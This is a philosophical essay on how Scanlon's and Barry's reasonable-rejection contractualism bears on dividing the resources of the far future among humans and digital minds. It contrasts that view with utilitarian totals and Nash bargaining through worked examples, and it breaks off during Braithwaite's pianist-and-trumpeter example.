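# Reasonable-rejection contractualism and the division of the long-term future

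## The division problem and three kinds of answer

Contractualism, in the narrow sense now usual in moral philosophy, is the view that people should act on principles they can justify to each person affected, because nobody could reasonably reject them. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it as an account of what people owe one another, and the British political philosopher Brian Barry adopted it as an account of social justice. Both wrote mainly about familiar human societies, but the idea also bears on how to divide the resources of the very long-term future among everyone who may have a claim to them. The claimants could include humans alive now, people not yet born, animals, and digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may have interests that matter morally.

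### What there is to divide

Most of what a civilisation could ever use is not on Earth. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight, so a country or company that captured a good part of it could outgrow all the others without firing a shot. Even that is small change. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

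Energy and matter are the basic resources. They can be used to produce computing power, which serves a digital mind roughly as food, shelter and time serve a human. Territory matters because whoever holds a star system controls its energy and matter.

The LessWrong post *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* (July 2026) argues that exact shares can matter even with so much to go round, because resources can extend life as well as provide luxuries. A tenth mansion adds little to anyone's life, but more usable energy lets a mind run for longer, so the owner of a thousand galaxies could live something like a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Someone could reply that the billionth year of a life is worth less than the hundredth. The post claims only that years do not obviously lose value as mansions do, but if that is even roughly right, large shares stay worth having long after further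 luxuries stop adding much.

MacAskill lists the questions that anyone proposing a division would have to settle, and admits he has no good answers. He asks whether all people should get equal shares and, if so, whether past generations, future generations or digital people count. He also asks what to do about people who don't want to own a distant star, how much should stay untouched as a nature reserve, and how much people should govern in common.

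### Why early shares could last

Existing law offers little guidance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from owning the Moon but created no court or police to enforce the ban, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026). Seventy countries have signed the non-binding Artemis Accords and are working out practical expectations for lunar missions without changing the treaty. A UN working group published a consolidated draft of principles on space resources in September 2026, according to Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026). These principles would also be non-binding, though Ünüvar thinks they may become the foundation of international law on the subject. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) wrote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the world was not yet seriously considering how to allocate resources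 beyond the solar system.

There could be little time to consider the division problem. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small, very fast probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each probe could carry an AI system and tiny robots to build industry on arrival. He expects this could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

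Whether the first shares would last depends a good deal on the balance between attack and defence. If conquering a star system takes far more resources than holding one, the first owners keep what they have, and any later change comes through trade or gifts, which start from the first allocation. The groups that are strongest when settlement begins would then stay strong under a rule of finders keepers, as would the richest bidders under an auction. An allocation reached by a carefully reasoned procedure would last just as well, along with any mistakes in it.

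Institutions could make the result last. MacAskill imagines two countries that sign a treaty, train an AI system whose goal is to enforce it, store copies in many places, and use the original to check that later versions have not drifted. Such a treaty could outlast everyone who signed it. This security could also be built in stages. A government that is secure for ten years can use them to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

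Distance makes correction harder still. News that someone had conquered a galaxy might take millions of years to reach its neighbours, so Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting an enforcing AI on each probe before it leaves. The essay concedes that this would itself be a lock-in event, and a bad one if the code were bad. It also says that without agreed rules, people might race to claim stars and burn up much of the energy they were racing for. Agreeing on rules therefore has a benefit apart from settling who gets what.

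All of this could turn out wrong. *on owning galaxies*, another forum post, dismisses the idea that shares in today's AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination. That doubt is fair about today's owners, but the division problem remains, because somebody or something will still end up in control of the stars if current ownership claims lapse.

A better reason for hope is that people could choose to leave shares undecided. The LessWrong post objects to the epilogue of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation. In the epilogue, people can sell their claims on space for assets on Earth, and the already wealthy end up with much more than the rest. The post proposes either forbidding such sales or allocating only the first thousand light-years now and leaving each more distant shell of space to a later process. MacAskill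 likewise favours laws that expire unless people renew them. But holding resources back is also a way of dividing them, and those who would have done well under an immediate division may object to the delay.

### Bargaining, total welfare and reasonable rejection

On one view, a division is right if self-interested parties would agree to it, given what each could get without an agreement. Barry called this justice as mutual advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* traces the approach to Thomas Hobbes and names David Gauthier as its most prominent modern defender. It has the merit of realism, because every party does at least as well as it would without a deal. MacAskill reasons this way when he suggests that the United States should commit to sharing the benefits of superintelligence, because 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance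 of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing.

The problem with bargaining is that more powerful parties get larger shares. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, write that bargaining comes "perilously close" to might makes right, and that it gives no guidance to a party who wants to help the vulnerable whatever their bargaining position. Bargaining may also cause practical harm. The LessWrong post credits the AI 2040 team with noticing that people who expect a split by bargaining power will spend the critical years competing for that power when they should be cooperating to reduce risk.

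Utilitarians instead choose the division that produces the most total welfare, summed over every being. A weak party's happiness counts as much as a strong party's, and ignoring power in this way is a large part of the view's appeal. Shares depend on efficiency, since resources add most to the total when they go to whoever gets the most well-being from them.

Scanlon and Barry hold that fair terms are those no one could reasonably reject. Each party may object on its own behalf, but a reasonable party also weighs the objections others would have to the alternatives. A group with no spacecraft would do badly in a bargain over the stars because it has almost nothing to threaten anyone with. It may still have an excellent reason to reject a rule that leaves it with no stars, and on this view its weak bargaining position does not reduce the weight of that reason.

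Scanlon introduced the idea in an essay, "Contractualism and Utilitarianism" (1982), and developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He wanted an alternative to utilitarianism that could explain why wronging a person is more than lowering total well-being. Barry was arguing against the bargainers. His *Theories of Justice* (1989) opened a multi-volume *Treatise on Social Justice*, and *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) continued it. Andrew Williams, reviewing the later volume in Times Higher Education ("Liberty, neutrality, equity", 1997), summed up the earlier one as an argument that justice expresses an impartial concern for others, whether or not we depend on them. In the 1995 book Barry used the 1982 form of Scanlon's test to work out what that concern requires, and called the resulting view justice as impartiality.

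### A human and a more efficient being

A small example helps to distinguish these answers. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between H, a human, and S, a being of some other kind. H gets 1 point of welfare from each unit, and S gets 1,000. Both already exist, neither has a prior claim to the resources, and each unit can go to only one of them. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the hundredth unit does as much good as the first.

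If H receives *x* units and S receives the rest, total welfare is

*x* + 1,000 × (100 − *x*) = 100,000 − 999*x*.

Each unit that goes to H therefore lowers the total by 999 points, and the total is largest when *x* is zero.

| Units to H | Units to S | H's welfare | S's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50,000 | 50,050 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 99,000 | 99,001 |
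| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

S would still get everything if its advantage were 1% instead of a thousandfold. If S got 1.01 points per unit, the total would be 101 − 0.01*x*, which is highest when *x* is zero.

Dropping the straight-line assumption barely helps H. Resources usually do less good the more of them one already has, so suppose that *x* units give H √*x* points, while *y* units give S 1,000√*y*. The total is now highest when a little more resource would do equal good in either place, which happens when S has a million times as much as H. Out of 100 units, H gets about one ten-thousandth of a unit. H gets even that only because the first small amount does so much good, and the calculation includes no entitlement to a share.

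Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which the more efficient beings get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent. In the original example, this lowers the total by only about 10 points out of 100,000. A utilitarian who is unsure of utilitarianism, or who wants to avoid a fight, has good reason to accept it. But one with neither concern would give S the last hundredth of a unit too, because that produces the greatest total.

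### Nozick's utility monster

S is a milder version of the "utility monsters" that the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). These creatures gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. Nozick wrote that utilitarianism seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". He took this to be plainly unacceptable, and concluded that something is wrong with a theory that implies it. One can accept his argument and still think that the monster's welfare matters, because the argument is against the claim that only the sum of welfare matters, regardless of who enjoys it and who makes sacrifices for it.

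A utilitarian might reply that no such being is possible. Derek Parfit granted in 1984 that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. But he also saw that this doesn't solve the problem for utilitarianism, because a large enough population of ordinary lives produces the same result, and large populations are not hard to imagine. Shulman and Bostrom add that digital minds might produce this result in several ways at once, which would turn the thought experiment into a practical problem.

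The other reply is to accept the conclusion, and there is some reason to distrust Nozick's wording. Shulman and Bostrom call the term "utility monster" pejorative and speak instead of a *super-beneficiary*, a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. S has done nothing wrong, and each unit withheld from S means 1,000 points of good life that nobody will live. The word "sacrifice" also accounts for some of the force of Nozick's verdict, because it suggests taking from people what they already have. When the resources are unclaimed stars, giving them to S takes nothing that H already has, though H may still end up with nothing to live on. Nozick's verdict therefore has somewhat less force in the division problem than in his own case.

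For the same reason, utilitarianism's rivals face the problem too. Many of them would stop the monster by forbidding anyone to kill people, or seize their property, to benefit someone else. A rule like that protects what people already have but doesn't cover what nobody owns yet. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that most reasonable non-utilitarian views are vulnerable to some degree. Even if everyone respects everyone's rights, super-beneficiaries could have the stronger claim to public aid and natural resources, and humans could then defensibly claim less. Bargaining theories avoid this only in the sense that S gets no more than its power can secure. If H held all the power, S might get nothing, however much S stood to gain.

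Refusing to add up welfare across individuals is not enough either. That refusal helps when small gains to many people would otherwise outweigh a large loss to one person, but here there are only two individuals, H and S. S loses 1,000 points for each unit that goes to H, while H loses one point for each unit that goes to S. Anyone who thinks that the bigger loss makes the stronger claim will therefore give each of the 100 units to S.

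## What makes a rejection reasonable

Whether reasonable rejection leaves H with anything depends on what counts as a reason for rejecting a principle, and on when such a reason is good enough. Scanlon has been revising his answers for more than forty years. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper for a New York University colloquium in October 2025, he admits to "some serious problems" with his own formulation, though he doesn't regret offering it. He does somewhat regret the name "contractualism", because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or imagined agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. The paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal or book since.

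### Scanlon's formula

In his 1982 essay, Scanlon called an act wrong if it would be forbidden by any system of rules that no one could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". His 1998 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, uses nearly the same wording but replaces "rules" with "principles".

"Informed" excludes agreement that rests on superstition or on false beliefs about what an action will do, even if the person had good grounds for them. "Unforced" excludes coercion and also the pressure of a weak bargaining position, where one side accepts poor terms because the other can hold out longer. "Reasonably" is relative to an aim. The imagined parties all want, equally strongly, to find principles that nobody else with the same aim could reasonably reject. Real people may not want this, but the principles still apply to them.

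Scanlon chose "no one could reject" over "everyone could accept" because of a point he took from Derek Parfit. Suppose that a principle brings severe hardship to some people, that an alternative would spare everyone anything so bad, and that the people who suffer are self-sacrificing enough to bear the hardship willingly. Accepting the principle would not be unreasonable of them, but neither would refusing it, and that is enough to put the principle in doubt. The point also applies to space, though Scanlon did not have it in mind. Some humans might gladly leave every star to more efficient beings, but their generosity wouldn't show that other humans must do the same.

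### The test step by step

The example of unclaimed stars only illustrates the method, since neither Scanlon nor Barry worked through such a case. The example starts from a principle, which for Scanlon is a general claim that certain reasons are enough to justify acting in a certain way under certain conditions. Finders keepers, as a principle, is the claim that reaching a star system first is reason enough to keep all of it for good, however badly others need it.

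The next step is to work out whose lives the principle would affect, and how. If people generally accepted finders keepers, some would arrive first and some too late. Others could never afford to launch anything, or would live as tenants in a star system that belonged to someone else. Objections have to come from standpoints like these, as Suikkanen (2005) explains in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*. Nobody knows in advance which individuals will end up where, so the reasons that go with each standpoint are *generic*, meaning that they rest on what people in general have reason to want. The tenants' objection is therefore no weaker if one tenant likes having a landlord. Suikkanen mentions that Thomas Pogge thinks this step takes more knowledge than people have. That worry grows when a rule may hold for millions of years.

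Each standpoint comes with *personal reasons*, which concern how living under the principle would affect the person who has them. Suikkanen's examples, taken from Scanlon's book, include bodily injury, being unable to rely on assurances, and being unable to give special attention to one's own projects, friends and family. Personal reasons needn't be selfish, since harm to a friend counts, and some don't concern welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a rule that allocates burdens by race with one that allocates the same burdens at random. Whoever gets the burden is equally badly off under either rule, but can also object to the disrespect under the racial rule. By the same reasoning, a digital mind might object to a rule that reserved the stars for biological creatures, even if its own share would otherwise have been small.

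*Impersonal reasons* are based on the value of an outcome rather than its effect on the person who gives the reason. Scanlon does not allow them as grounds for rejection. A tenant may object to living at a landlord's mercy, but nobody may object that a galaxy full of landlords would be ugly or that total welfare would be higher under a different rule. In the case of H and S, S can still object to losing 1,000 points with each unit that goes to H, because that loss is its own, but it cannot also object that the outcome is impersonally worse.

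Some people sympathetic to the theory dislike this restriction. Parfit calls the 1998 book the best on ethics of the twentieth century, but revises its theory in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*. In Parfit's preferred version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may also reject a principle on impersonal grounds. The theory then agrees with rule consequentialism, on which people should follow the rules that would make things go best. Suikkanen suggests that Scanlon kept the restriction because people have only their own lives to live, and because it explains why small benefits to many people do not justify a heavy burden on a few. The restriction matters a lot in the division problem because, if total welfare could count as an objection, reasonable rejection would hardly be a separate answer from the utilitarian one.

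An objection succeeds or fails by comparison with the objections to the alternatives. In 1982 Scanlon looked first at the people who would do worst under a principle, since they are the likeliest to have a good objection, but he did not let the worst-off win automatically. How bad is their position in absolute terms? How much would an alternative improve it, and what would that cost someone else? Suppose the alternative to finders keepers lets first arrivals keep what they reach only once everyone else has enough for a full life. Under plain finders keepers, people without spacecraft might have nothing to live on. Under the alternative, first arrivals give up part of a surplus. Unless giving it up would ruin them, or stop anyone from settling at all, theirs looks like much the weaker objection, and plain finders keepers probably fails. (Scanlon used to compare only the strongest single objection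 on each side, a method he has now given up.)

More than one principle may survive the test. Scanlon expected this, because there are many decent ways of defining a duty such as keeping agreements, and none is easier to reject than the rest. Once one of them becomes the convention, it is wrong to ignore it. Adams (2001) points out that every surviving set of principles could still forbid some types of action, but leaves open whether they would forbid enough. It is also possible that no principle survives. Scanlon mentions, as one of the darker possibilities, that morality may fail in its aim of being justifiable to everyone, and he allows that some questions about reasons may have no definite answer. The test might therefore rule out some divisions of the stars and leave people to choose among the others by some further procedure.

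### Why principles and not single acts

Scanlon tests principles because people have reason to care about more than the effects of one act at a time. Small effects can add up for a single person. Parfit's example is pollution, where each act may cost other people less than ten cents, or shorten their lives by less than a minute, but many such acts together do real damage. The burdens of following a principle can also add up. Pulling one child out of a pond is a small sacrifice, but a principle that requires it could heavily burden someone who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised.

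Another consideration is *security*, which Scanlon adopts from John Stuart Mill. People want others to stay out of their homes, and to be justifiably confident that others will. They get this confidence from knowing that other people accept a principle against intruding, and it is valuable even when no one would have intruded.

Promises are the clearest case. If a principle let people break a promise whenever doing so would help a third party slightly more than keeping it would help the person relying on it, promises would be meaningless, and anyone who needs to give or rely on them could reject the principle. But someone in desperate need could reject a principle that allowed no exceptions. An acceptable principle must allow some, though Scanlon doesn't think anyone can state in the abstract how serious the need must be. That depends on how much good an exception would do and how much allowing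 such exceptions would damage everyone's ability to rely on promises.

A utilitarian can also value security, as Mill did. But if a rule matters only as a means to the greatest good, there is no reason to keep it when breaking it does more good. In Scanlon's test, the wish for security is a reason to reject any principle that allows that exception, so there is still a reason to keep the rule even when a single violation would do more good.

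This counts against a rule that keeps moving resources to whoever could currently gain most from them. Nobody could plan a life under such a rule, not even S, because an even more efficient being might turn up. Security is less relevant to who should first get an unclaimed star, but it still has some relevance. Scanlon also recognises the security of being able to rely on help, and people without spacecraft could appeal to that in asking for a guaranteed minimum.

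The legal philosopher Liam Murphy thinks the whole approach confuses morality with legislation. Real legislators can consider what a law would do because enforcement and acceptance ensure that most people comply. Someone thinking about morality has no reason to assume any particular level of acceptance, so Murphy considers the effects of imagined acceptance morally irrelevant. *Maxim and Principle Contractualism* (2024) proposes avoiding this problem within the theory by evaluating the maxims that a person's action might reflect instead of principles for everyone's behaviour.

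Scanlon now concedes that he overlooked how often the wrong lies in breaking an established norm, as when someone ignores the rules that protect the ozone layer although one person's emissions make no real difference. When people need a norm but follow none of the several possible ones, quietly following one is no better than doing nothing. People should make some effort to establish one, perhaps by following it publicly as a sign of good faith. The argument does not determine which norm that should be.

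Space resources fit this description rather well, since states have no agreed rule for sharing them. Murphy's objection is also weaker there than in private morality. A division of the stars would probably be a treaty or law with some means of enforcement, and Murphy accepts that legislators may consider the effects of general compliance.

### How other people's reasons count

Scanlon calls this form of justification *interactive*. Whether a person has sufficient reason to reject a principle depends partly on other people's reasons for wanting what the principle would give them. Pleasures and pains are not interactive in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that reasonable people withdraw an objection when they see that someone else's is more pressing, but it would make no sense for someone to withdraw a pain.

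The American philosopher Gerald Gaus also wanted rules that can be justified to each person, but he left out the interaction between different people's reasons. As Scanlon describes his view, every citizen must have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a rule to having none. Other people's reasons matter to a citizen only if that citizen cares about them or is affected by what those people are likely to do. A single person who thinks the needy don't deserve help can therefore block any duty to help them. Gaus saw this as respect for each citizen, but Scanlon asks whether it respects the people whose need goes unmet because someone thinks them unworthy. If the stars were divided under Gaus's test, one indifferent spacefaring nation could block any duty to leave something for latecomers.

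Interaction pushes towards heavy demands, because once the reasons of people in need count in full, it becomes hard to defend keeping much that would do them far more good. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford concluded in 2003 that no one could reasonably reject an exceedingly demanding principle of aid. Scanlon doesn't think this is an objection in itself, because morality may be very demanding. Such demands mean that someone with a large share can't defend keeping it just by pointing out that giving it up would hurt.

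A utilitarian might accept all this and say that, once everyone's reasons are considered, the only reasonable thing to do is agree to whatever produces the most welfare. Darwall raises this challenge in *Contractualism, Root and Branch* and finds Scanlon's 1982 answer not wholly satisfying. He answers instead that contractualism starts from everyone's equal standing to demand justifications from everyone else. A person with a heavy burden can then ask what reason others have for imposing it, and "the total is higher" isn't any particular person's reason. This seems right as an account of the theory, but it means that the test isn't a neutral way for a utilitarian and a contractualist to settle their dispute.

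### Why anyone should accept the result

Even after the test has produced a division of the stars, someone who does badly under it can ask why it should be binding. Scanlon calls this the *question of acceptance*. It covers more than "Why be moral?", because people who accept moral standards also accept limits on what they can demand of others. When we debate how much the owner of a thousand galaxies has to give up, we can easily forget that the people who would live with the consequences if the owner gave up nothing also need a reason to accept the rule.

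Elizabeth Anscombe thought that the idea of moral law made sense when people believed in a divine lawgiver and became empty without one. Jeremy Bentham thought that words like "right" and "wrong" had meaning only when they referred to utility. Scanlon agrees with both that morality's authority needs explaining. He explains it by saying that people have good reason to want to live with others on terms that take everyone's reasons into account. If somebody complains about a principle, one can reply that their objections were given as much weight as anyone else's in justifying it.

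In 1982 Scanlon described this as a desire to be able to justify one's conduct to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. He thought that moral education cultivates this desire, and didn't claim that everyone has it by nature. He thought it was quite strong in most people, though easily deflected by self-interest and self-deception. Most people, in his view, will go to great lengths to avoid admitting that they can't justify what they do.

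Nicholas Southwood, another contractualist, thinks Scanlon's answer isn't fundamental enough. Scanlon replies that he doesn't see how to go any deeper. He says claims about reasons are the bedrock, "or perhaps I should say the shifting sand", on which everyone has to stand.

Other critics think the answer is unnecessary. They argue that the reason not to punch people is that it hurts, and that there is no need to add a wish to be justifiable. Suikkanen doubts that every reason for rejecting a principle is also a direct reason against the act, and gives drunk driving as an example. The example may work because most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, so on most nights there is no victim whose injury could be the reason against driving. Taking a distant star is similar, since it may hurt nobody the taker could name, and sympathy alone may not be enough to stop it.

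Scanlon's answer explains why the result deserves acceptance, but a party that doesn't care about justifying itself may ignore the reason he gives. The owner of the only launch site, for example, may not accept the result.

### Barry's version

The critical article *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial* (1996) lists the main differences between Barry's version of the test and Scanlon's, including that Barry wanted a theory of justice while Scanlon wanted one of morality. This gap is now smaller because Scanlon had narrowed his subject by 1998, as he told Ariella Reynolds in an interview. The article argues that Barry's more limited aim causes a problem. He grants that people have moral motives besides the wish for reasonable agreement, and it's unclear why that wish should always override them. Someone might, for instance, sincerely believe that people should leave other galaxies alone. Scanlon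 may face the same question now that he also leaves part of morality outside his theory.

Barry also uses "everyone could reasonably accept" and "no one could reasonably reject" interchangeably, because he thinks nothing important depends on the choice. But the choice might matter for a division of the stars. Suppose every human could reasonably accept a division that gave humans nothing, but at least one could also reasonably reject it. The division would pass under the first wording and fail under the second. The second wording, which is Scanlon's, therefore better protects someone who would refuse a sacrifice that others would generously accept.

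The last difference is one that Barry does not acknowledge. In Scanlon's original test, the number of people who object has nothing to do with whether a rejection is reasonable, and one person with a good enough reason can defeat a principle that everyone else likes. Barry often brings quantities into his arguments, and *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial* warns that this threatens the logic of the whole test. If digital minds can copy themselves, a rule that counts heads could hand the decision to whoever makes the most copies. (Scanlon now lets numbers matter too, but in a different way.)

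Both men preferred this set-up to that of the American philosopher John Rawls, whose parties choose principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they will turn out to be. Barry adopted Scanlon's alternative, in which people know their own situation and look for terms that others can't reasonably reject. Scanlon objected that the veil turns a question about many people into a choice by one self-interested person. Someone with an equal chance of being anybody might choose the rule with the highest average welfare and accept a small risk of a wretched life. But the people who got those wretched lives could still reasonably object if nobody would do nearly so badly under another rule. With an even chance of being H or S, a chooser who maximised expected welfare would give S all 100 units, for an expected 50,000 points. H would get no chance to object. Rawls did not think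 his parties would gamble like this. Scanlon thought the mistake came earlier, in replacing justification to each person with self-interested choice, though he agreed that imagining oneself ignorant is a useful way to correct for bias.

### The circularity objection

Many critics have faulted both Barry and Scanlon for not defining precisely what "reasonable" means, as Dowding notes in *The Role of Political Argument in Justice as Impartiality*. Some go further and argue that the word brings in the moral answer that the test is supposed to produce. The argument runs like this:

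1. An act is wrong because someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it.
2. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on which objections count and on whether they are strong enough.
3. Nobody can decide that without already relying on judgements about what is wrong or unfair, or about how much people owe each other.
4. So the test explains wrongness by appealing to wrongness. People who already know what is wrong don't need it, and people who don't know can't use it.

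Suikkanen counts seventeen philosophers who made objections of this kind after Scanlon's 1998 book appeared. Judith Thomson had already made one in 1990, using the example of torturing babies for fun. Anyone would reject a principle allowing such torture because it is plainly cruel and wrong, so the rejection can't explain why it is wrong.

The argument depends on the third premise, and part of that premise has a standard answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "because it is wrong" isn't the kind of reason anyone can use in the test, since wrongness is not something that happens to a person. A victim of torture objects to the torture. Suikkanen treats "cruel" similarly. Cruel acts cause severe physical or psychological damage, which counts as an objection, and the verdict that the acts are wrong comes afterwards.

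The philosopher Brad Hooker and others suspect that when people weigh how large a sacrifice someone must make to help a stranger, they just consult the moral intuitions they already have. Suikkanen answers that the relevant intuitions are about what a person has reason to avoid in life, and that people can correct them. Someone may think that a wide duty to help would leave no time for anything else, and then notice that taxes and fire departments help many people without interrupting anyone's day. People can also catch each other using inconsistent standards. This is a good answer to the charge that the weighing is arbitrary, but it doesn't establish that the weighing is free of moral judgement.

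Barry accepted the charge. In a passage that *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial* quotes, he says he has clearly introduced substantive moral ideas and is "not in the least embarrassed" about it. The article argues that he needs to explain why those ideas, and not his opponents', are independent of any particular view of the good life.

In his more careful reply of October 2025, Scanlon grants that there may be a problem but denies that it comes from the word "reasonable". What is reasonable for someone is just what that person has sufficient reason to do, given a specified range of considerations. Calling a man unreasonable because he won't believe what the evidence clearly supports isn't a moral criticism. The moral content of the test lies in the range of considerations. Scanlon admits only personal reasons, takes everybody's into account, and treats similar reasons of different people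 as equally important. He agrees that these conditions have a moral character.

He argues that whether that is a fault depends on what the theory is for. A theory of which acts are wrong can include moral claims and be incomplete but still useful. An answer to the question of acceptance has to meet a stricter standard, because it can't assume the authority it is trying to explain. Suppose a settler's lawyer said that no one could reasonably reject finders keepers because finders have a right to what they find. This wouldn't answer the people left with nothing, who want to know why they should respect such a right. (Scanlon's own example is a right to one's organs.) He thinks the equal treatment of reasons avoids this problem, because he defends it as part of an appealing way to live with others and not as something to which people have a prior right.

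The defence works only for people who find that way of living appealing. Gaus had a different idea of respect, and Scanlon acknowledges that their disagreement is, in a broad sense, a moral one. So the account does start from a moral commitment, but a very general one that leaves open who should get which star.

Scanlon concedes more about the weighing itself. He considers whether a question of prudence could replace the question of how to weigh different people's claims. Under a general principle, each person might end up on either side, so people could ask, thinking only of themselves, whether it would be worth giving up secure possession of their own organs for the power to demand one from somebody else. If the two questions always had the same answer, that would be some reassurance that neither needs a moral judgement. But he finds that the answers can differ. Two sensible people might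 make opposite choices, and accepting an arrangement for oneself is different from imposing it on someone who has good reason to prefer the other. He still thinks that the judgement between people might not be a moral one, but he can no longer show it this way.

He also admits that the judgements of sufficiency can be much less clear than the conclusions they are supposed to explain. It seems obvious that people may keep their organs, but far less obvious how the reasons on each side compare. He now says that whether an interest is relevant to a decision is, broadly speaking, a moral question, which makes the theory less powerful as an explanation. He defends the theory by asking what the alternative would be. If people's entitlement to their organs is simply a moral fact with no further explanation, why should someone dying for lack of an organ accept it as a justification?

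These concessions matter differently for the far future than for promises or torture. In cases about promises or torture, people usually know the answer before they weigh the reasons. That answer can influence their weighing, but they can also use it to check the result. Few people have firm convictions about what a latecomer to a galaxy may demand, or about how much a mind like S can ask of a human. They are therefore less likely to arrive at an answer just because they already held it, but also less likely to notice when they have weighed the reasons badly.

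## Why fair terms are not bargaining outcomes

In *Theories of Justice*, Barry argued at length against treating fair terms as the outcome of a bargain. Working out a bargain requires knowing only what each party wants and what each could get without a deal. This is attractive for a problem as unfamiliar as dividing the stars, because people who are afraid of weighing reasons badly would not have to weigh them at all. In Barry's view, though, facts about what parties want and could get without a deal show who is stronger, and being stronger is no reason to get more.

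### Justice as mutual advantage

According to the theory of justice as mutual advantage, just rules are the ones people would agree to because everyone does better under them than with no agreement. Weale (2010), in *Brian Michael Barry*, a British Academy memoir, gives David Hume's theory of property as an example. Hume held that secure possession gives a person title to a thing because treating it that way is to the general advantage. The same argument could defend a finders-keepers rule in space. If the alternative were a war over every star system, even latecomers might prefer to let the first arrivals keep what they had.

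David Gauthier turned the idea into a complete moral theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He modelled the social contract as a bargaining problem (*Game Theory and Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), which consists of the outcomes the parties could reach together and a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. For Hobbes, the disagreement point was life without a government. In a division of the stars, it might be whatever each party could seize and hold.

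### Bargaining between H and S

The most widely used solution is the one John Nash proposed in 1950. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) defines it, it is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two parties' payoffs under the deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their payoffs without one. Neither party accepts less than it would get without a deal.

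Suppose that H and S fail to agree about their 100 units, and that H would then end up with 10 and S with 70. The other 20 would go to waste in the fight. H gets 1 point of welfare from each unit and S gets 1,000, so if a deal gives H *h* units and S *s* units, the product is

(*h* − 10) × (1,000*s* − 70,000) = 1,000 × (*h* − 10) × (*s* − 70).

A deal saves 20 units for them to share. If each gains 10, the product of their gains is 100. If one gains 12 and the other 8, the product is 96, and it keeps falling as the split gets more uneven. So each party gains 10, which leaves H with 20 units and S with 80. The factor of 1,000 multiplies the product for every possible deal equally, so it doesn't affect which deal has the highest product. S would get 80 units whether it were a million times as efficient as H or half as efficient.

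In this example, then, each party gets what it could have had anyway plus half of whatever is left:

| H without a deal | S without a deal | Left over | H's share | S's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Nash had a good reason to ignore the 1,000. As Shulman and Bostrom note, in the standard theory of utility one can multiply all of an agent's payoffs by the same number without changing any of its choices. The size of the numbers therefore says nothing about how one agent's gains compare with another's. (Diminishing returns make a small difference. In the square-root version of the example, H gets about 19.4 units instead of 20, but the 1,000 still drops out.)

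S's efficiency therefore has no effect on H's share, but S's power can reduce it. S can also gain from threats. If S found a way to cut H's fallback from 10 units to 8 while lowering its own from 70 to 69, S's share of the deal would rise from 80 to 80.5. S would only need to be able to make the threat, even though carrying it out would leave both of them worse off.

Bargaining theorists also disagree about which solution is right. Gauthier preferred to compare each party's gain with the most it could have hoped to gain, which in this example also gives 20 and 80. Another solution makes gains proportional to some independent measure of what is fair. If that measure were equal gains in welfare, S would get only about a fiftieth of a unit beyond its 70, because that small fraction already gives S as many points as H gets from nearly 20 units. Nash's solution is awkward too, because a party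 can end up worse off when new outcomes become possible, even if all of them would be better for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no solution is clearly best, and that anyone who picks one takes on some normative judgements. So bargaining theory doesn't avoid those judgements as completely as it first seemed to.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

Barry opens *Theories of Justice* with a much smaller dispute, which the philosopher Richard Braithwaite invented for his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in 1954. Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, are bachelors who live in adjoining flats, and each spoils the other's music if both play at once. On any evening there are four possibilities, and Braithwaite gave each man a payoff for each of them:

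| | Luke (piano) | Matthew (trumpet) |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Luke and Matthew will do best by taking turns, but they have to agree on how many evenings each gets. Both playing at once is the worst outcome for Luke. Matthew dislikes it too, but he dislikes silence more. If they can't agree and both play every night, Luke suffers more, and Matthew can use this to press for better terms. Game theorists call this a *threat advantage*.

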